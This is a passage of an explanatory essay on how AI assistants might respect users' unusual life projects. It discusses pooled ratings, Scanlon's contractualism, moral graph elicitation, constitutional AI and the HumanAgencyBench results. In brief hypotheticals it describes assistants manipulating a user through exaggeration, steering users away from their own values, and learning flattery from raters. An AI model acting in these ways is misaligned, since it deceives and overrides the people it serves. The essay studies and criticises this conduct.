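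Coase's argument can still hold in both cases if "efficient" means only that no further deal would benefit everyone. But who keeps the recordings may still depend on who starts with the rights. The price Mira would accept for them depends on how much they matter to her, while the amount she can pay to save them also depends on her savings. A rich collector with a mild interest in old tapes could afford to save recordings that she couldn't.

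Giving everyone the same budget would remove the advantage of wealth, but 200,000 viewers together could still outbid her, as with storable votes.

Some things also shouldn't be for sale. Tomas can tell his agent never to trade away his day of rest. But if agents had to respect every such claim, people would have a reason to invent commitments. The film club, for example, could claim a sacred duty to show Westerns. Mira's agent can therefore protect her recordings only if a rule made before the bargaining starts prohibits anyone from deleting them without her consent.

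## Can shared rules make an assistant respect projects that most people do not share?

People who have no project like Mira's would need to support a rule against deleting her recordings, and a rule telling assistants to help her with the dictionary instead of talking her out of it. Developers could still get such rules from pooled judgements if they asked people how an assistant should treat its users rather than how those users should live.

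Developers could ask 100 raters whether they would rather spend a month's leave at home or on Mira's recording trip, and 95 might choose home. Or they could show the raters a request in which Mira explains her dictionary, and ask which answer helps her more, a plan for the recording trip or advice to rest. Ninety might pick the plan, even if none of them had any interest in compiling a dictionary. A standard reward model trained on the first set of choices would score staying at home about 2.9 points above the trip, while one trained on the second set would score the plan about 2.2 points above the advice to rest.

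With this approach, it also matters less that hardly anyone resembles Mira. A norm such as "help people with their own long-term projects, as long as these harm nobody" refers to a different project for each user, so an assistant following it would help Mira with her dictionary and Lena with her brother's care. People can support the norm without sharing either commitment.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with norms for its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. They think society has to decide what that is, but they make some suggestions:

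- A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. It wouldn't conclude from Mira's refusal of a promotion that she wants an easier life.
- When neither of two options is clearly better, it helps her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.
- It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It also lets those values change, without manipulating or restricting her.
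- It respects other people. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to dissuade him, and it might refuse to help.

They also claim that training on ratings already works partly like this. Developers typically ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would want for themselves, so the ratings are evidence about a standard, although engineers usually call them preferences.

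That fairly describes what developers ask for, but raters may answer a different question. A rater who is asked whether an assistant helped Mira well may just pick the advice he would have given her. Participants in *PRISM-X* rewarded flattery, which most people don't consider part of good help.

Raters can also overlook the same harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain demeaning remarks about a minority, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to choose raters from the people an answer is most likely to affect, who also tend to know more about the harm. People who keep a day of rest could judge the advice given to Tomas. Developers could also allow vetoes, for example by letting copyright holders stop a chatbot from reproducing their stories even if most users would enjoy them.

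### Could anyone reasonably reject it?

A veto for copyright holders needs a justification, since most users would be happier without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest Scanlon's contractualism, which he set out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if it would break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People test a principle by comparing the objections that individuals could make to it with those they could make to the alternatives, without adding up different people's objections.

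In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. His rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to free him. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer can complain only about missing part of a match, and millions of such complaints don't combine into one that is stronger than Jones's.

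The same comparison can be made for the archive, using the invented scale from earlier:

1. Suppose the archive may destroy the basis of someone's life's work whenever the total gain to others is larger. Mira's objection to this principle is her loss of 1,000 points.
2. Suppose instead that the archive may not do so for the sake of small gains. Each film viewer's objection is the 0.01 points that he misses.
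3. Mira's objection is far stronger than any single viewer's, so she can reasonably reject the first principle, and no viewer can reasonably reject the second merely because he misses a film.

The number of viewers isn't part of the comparison, so a larger audience can't outweigh her objection. But a patient whose treatment depended on the storage space could have a stronger one.

If the archive can save either Mira's recordings or those of a hundred other scholars, each scholar's objection is as strong as hers, so it isn't obvious how the numbers can matter under the test. Scanlon argues that numbers can break ties, but critics doubt that he can say this without adding up people's claims after all.

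Risk raises another problem, because contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after it is known who will lose. In the earlier example, 1,000 people each accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing their project in return for a faster bus. Nobody has much of an objection beforehand, but the person who loses their project has a very strong one afterwards.

The points also make the comparison look more precise than it is. Scanlon doesn't measure an objection by how strongly a person feels, so Mira has to give reasons that others can recognise. She could point out that people can hardly undertake long projects if others may destroy the materials whenever they like, which even a viewer who had never cared about a language could understand.

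Gabriel puts more emphasis on how people arrive at the principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on work he published with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) proposes that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. People often propose aligning AI with human intentions or with the trio "helpful, honest and harmless". He and Keeling think both approaches give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neglect the need to justify what the system does to those people, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable.

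On this account, the archive would owe Mira fair treatment as well as an accurate estimate of her loss. It would also owe fair treatment to the viewers and the speakers on the recordings. But Mira could still lose under a fair process, and people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried out a way of collecting such norms from the public, which they call moral graph elicitation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. It had six steps:

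1. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If she gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protects, when she had lived by it herself, or whom she admires for doing so.
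3. GPT-4 turned her answers into a "values card", with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means. For dinner with an old friend, for example, it would include whether a restaurant allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. She could edit the card until she was satisfied.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. A wiser value, in this method, clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns, so the person no longer needs the old one.
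5. When a majority agreed that one card was wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress, the program drew an arrow to the wiser card. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.
6. An algorithm called PageRank, which Google developed for ranking web pages, picked out the winning cards for each context.

PageRank can give a different result from counting arrows. Suppose people ask about weekend work, and three cards, on ambition, thrift and loyalty to colleagues, each have an arrow to a card on protecting time to rest. That card has an arrow to a fifth, on asking what the free day is for. In a simplified version of the calculation, each card starts with 1 point and passes 85 per cent of its total along its arrow. The card on rest gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 points, and the fifth card gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. The fifth card ranks first with a single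 incoming arrow because that arrow comes from a card that many people already consider wise.

Someone with rare experience could therefore contribute a winning card, as long as other people recognised its wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues report signs of this in the abortion scenario, where a card from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top as more people took part. A person with a life's work might similarly point out something other participants had never considered.

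The trial involved 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which each card counted as wiser than the next. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

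These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, but they mostly show that people liked the process. Klingefjord and colleagues concentrate on collecting and combining values, so they say little about how a model trained on the graph would treat anyone. Participants endorsed cards written for their own scenario and cards written for other scenarios at the same rate, about 38 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but cards too general to fit any question closely could produce the same result.

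The interview may be the weakest step for handling commitments. In one of the paper's examples, the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" corresponds to a card about helping someone find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many unbelievers could support that card, but it no longer mentions religion. If Tomas began by saying that the day belongs to God, he might end up with a card about stepping back from work, and a free Tuesday would fit that card without satisfying him.

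People whose first answers sounded like slogans felt as well represented as everyone else, so they may not have minded the change. But they judged their cards after talking with the chatbot that had helped write them. *Full-Stack Alignment*, in which Edelman and colleagues develop the method further, warns that in long conversations it is hard to tell what a user wants from what a model suggested and she accepted.

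They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant might ask whether she means enjoying physical activity or improving her test results. A thick model of Tomas's commitment would include its religious purpose, so an assistant could infer that moving the day to Tuesday would be unacceptable.

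Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI representatives that use moral graphs to speak for the public when decisions come too fast for ordinary politics. In one of their examples, a company's AI gets permits for a project before the many people it would displace can respond. Such a representative might object to deleting Mira's recordings even though nobody had voted on dictionaries. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical and leave open whether moral graph elicitation would work with larger and more diverse populations.

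### Written principles

Developers can also write the rules down. In constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers using a short list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train the assistant on those comparisons. In the collective version, which Anthropic tried in 2023, members of the public propose principles on a website called Polis and vote on one another's proposals. The principles with the broadest support go into the constitution.

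Klingefjord and colleagues complain that people agree most easily on vague statements, such as that the AI should be fun or should always do the right thing. They imagine a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin and is bored at school. When they asked Claude 2.1 to choose the most relevant principle from a constitution of such statements, one of its choices was to avoid seeming to give medical advice. In their own version, GPT-4 draws on values cards for each reply, which give it much more specific guidance. They chose this comparison themselves, and it favours their method. Vague principles can also help people with rare projects, because voters who would reject a rule about days of rest may support one such as "respect people's beliefs".

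AI companies' own documents now address this question in more detail. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy, but generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people on their own terms and, where feasible, to act in ways that people with very different views could reasonably accept. This last aim is close to Scanlon's idea. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public set of rules for its models, OpenAI tells assistants never to steer users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda.

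Such rules clearly support helping Mira plan her trip, but it is less clear what they require on the evening when Tomas is tired and wants to accept a shift. Respecting his autonomy could mean booking the shift or reminding him of what he said last month. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful might supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

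Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that somebody always has to interpret general principles in context. He cites findings that, in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. A developer therefore can't tell from the written principles alone how a model will apply "respect autonomy". Razeghi adds that testing the model on a fixed set of texts may miss failures that appear only in its answers to real users.

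### How do assistants treat unusual values?

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *HumanAgencyBench*. They wrote sets of simulated requests for six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. In one set, each user holds a highly unconventional value and faces a decision where it conflicts with an ordinary benefit. For example, a user who cares deeply about palindromes might have to choose between them and money. A good answer accepts the value and helps the user act on it instead of steering them towards the money.

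For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 requests and graded their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar requests and used the most typical one from each. Another model, o3, then graded the assistants' answers. Every answer started with 10 points and lost points for each fault on a list.

The 25 assistants scored 42.1 per cent on average for respecting unusual values. Meta's models did best, with 56.2 per cent, followed by xAI's with 52. Anthropic's did worst, with 25.1, although they scored highest across the six behaviours combined.

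| Behaviour | Average score | What it would mean for Lena, Tomas or Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting unusual values | 42.1% | Helping Mira with her dictionary when other work pays better |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Not deciding for Lena whether to move to another city |
| Asking for missing information | 24.2% | Finding out that Tomas keeps a day of rest before planning his week |

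On important decisions, the typical assistant hesitated but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on this measure and xAI's averaged 17.8, so part of xAI's high score for unusual values may come from doing whatever users ask. Such an assistant would help Tomas keep his day of rest, but would also help him break it if he asked later that day.

Most of the older assistants almost never asked for missing information, but four of the latest models in the test scored between 62 and 81 per cent. Asking matters because an assistant can't follow a norm about users' projects if it doesn't know what those projects are. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may behave differently.

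The grades seem reasonably sound. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the answers, and o3's grades matched their average judgement more closely than individual people's grades matched one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 and the average person scored 0.32.

The larger doubt is whether these requests are a good test of how an assistant treats commitments. The researchers used values about things like colours and numbers, and deliberately avoided political and religious values because these raise questions about other people's well-being and can trigger safety filters. An assistant might reasonably suspect that someone who gives up money for palindromes is joking or unwell, and still fully respect a day of rest. Or it might accept a harmless oddity but argue with a religious rule. Each test also consisted of a single request, so the results don't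 show whether an assistant would keep supporting a project for months.

### Who decides which projects are reasonable?

Shared norms come from many people's judgements, so they share some of the problems of pooled preferences. Suppose a woman wants to spend ten years and most of her savings copying scripture by hand. If 70 of 100 raters think a good assistant would talk her out of it, the assistant will learn to do that. The majority has then decided whether her project deserves help, even though the raters never said how they want to live themselves. In a moral graph, too, a card about her kind of devotion can count as wiser than another only if a majority judges it wiser.

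One option is to ask people about general norms before they consider particular projects. Many of the 70 probably have some attachment that would look strange to others, so they might prefer assistants to help everyone with lawful projects that harm nobody. They would then have a reason to let the woman copy her scripture. But as Razeghi's argument implies, someone would still have to decide whether spending her savings counts as harm, perhaps to her children.

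Scanlon's test gives a different answer because it compares the strength of people's objections instead of counting votes. The 70 may find her plan foolish, but they have only a weak objection to an assistant that helps her, since this takes nothing from them. She has a strong objection to an assistant that keeps undermining the main work of her life. But people also disagree about which objections are reasonable, and if developers or an AI system decide this for everyone, the result depends heavily on whether they can imagine a life like hers.

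Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement often matters less than it seems. When a system has little effect on others, people who can't agree on shared norms can each use a system that suits them. When it does affect others, the researchers expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Developers could also model what people would agree to if they negotiated, which saves time but gives the modellers more influence. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin similarly suggest that AI systems could use a form of contractualist reasoning centred on impartial deliberation.

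Other critics think that agreement is the wrong basis altogether. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's values often damage their own societies, even when coherent and locally accepted. If enough of the people negotiating the norms approve of bribery, a fair procedure may endorse it. They want developers to hold every AI system to the same fixed minimum standard instead. Each system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, it can adapt to people's different values.

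Under Kazeev and Phan's rules, honesty is a constraint, so no benefit can justify dishonesty. Suppose an assistant predicted that Lena would be happier in another city, and that she would move if it exaggerated how good the local care home was. A system that only maximised good outcomes might exaggerate, but the rules forbid this however much she would gain.

Tomas's, Mira's and Lena's commitments seem compatible with this floor. Kazeev and Phan oppose training an AI to share the values of a devout traditionalist, but an assistant doesn't have to share Tomas's faith to keep his Saturdays free. They also say the user's goal determines what counts as success, so an assistant should judge its help to Mira by the progress of her dictionary, not her income.

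Lawfulness could be more of a threat. If a government banned publications in Mira's language, her dictionary would become illegal. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and mainly want to prevent things like fraud, bribery and fabricated evidence. Still, some commitments have required people to break the law, and an assistant with a strict rule against helping people do so would side with the government.

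The floor also needs its own justification. Kazeev and Phan say that it represents what people want from AI on reflection, and that developers can check most of it against facts instead of approval. The appeal to reflection raises the difficulties of extrapolation again, since people might still disagree after reflecting. A contractualist could instead accept most of the floor because nobody can reasonably object, for example, to an assistant that refuses to lie to them.

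But the floor would not save Mira's recordings, because the archive's system could delete them competently, accurately, honestly and lawfully. Only a further rule about what the archive may destroy would prevent that, and whoever wrote it would have to decide how much of a scholar's life must depend on a collection before the collection is protected.
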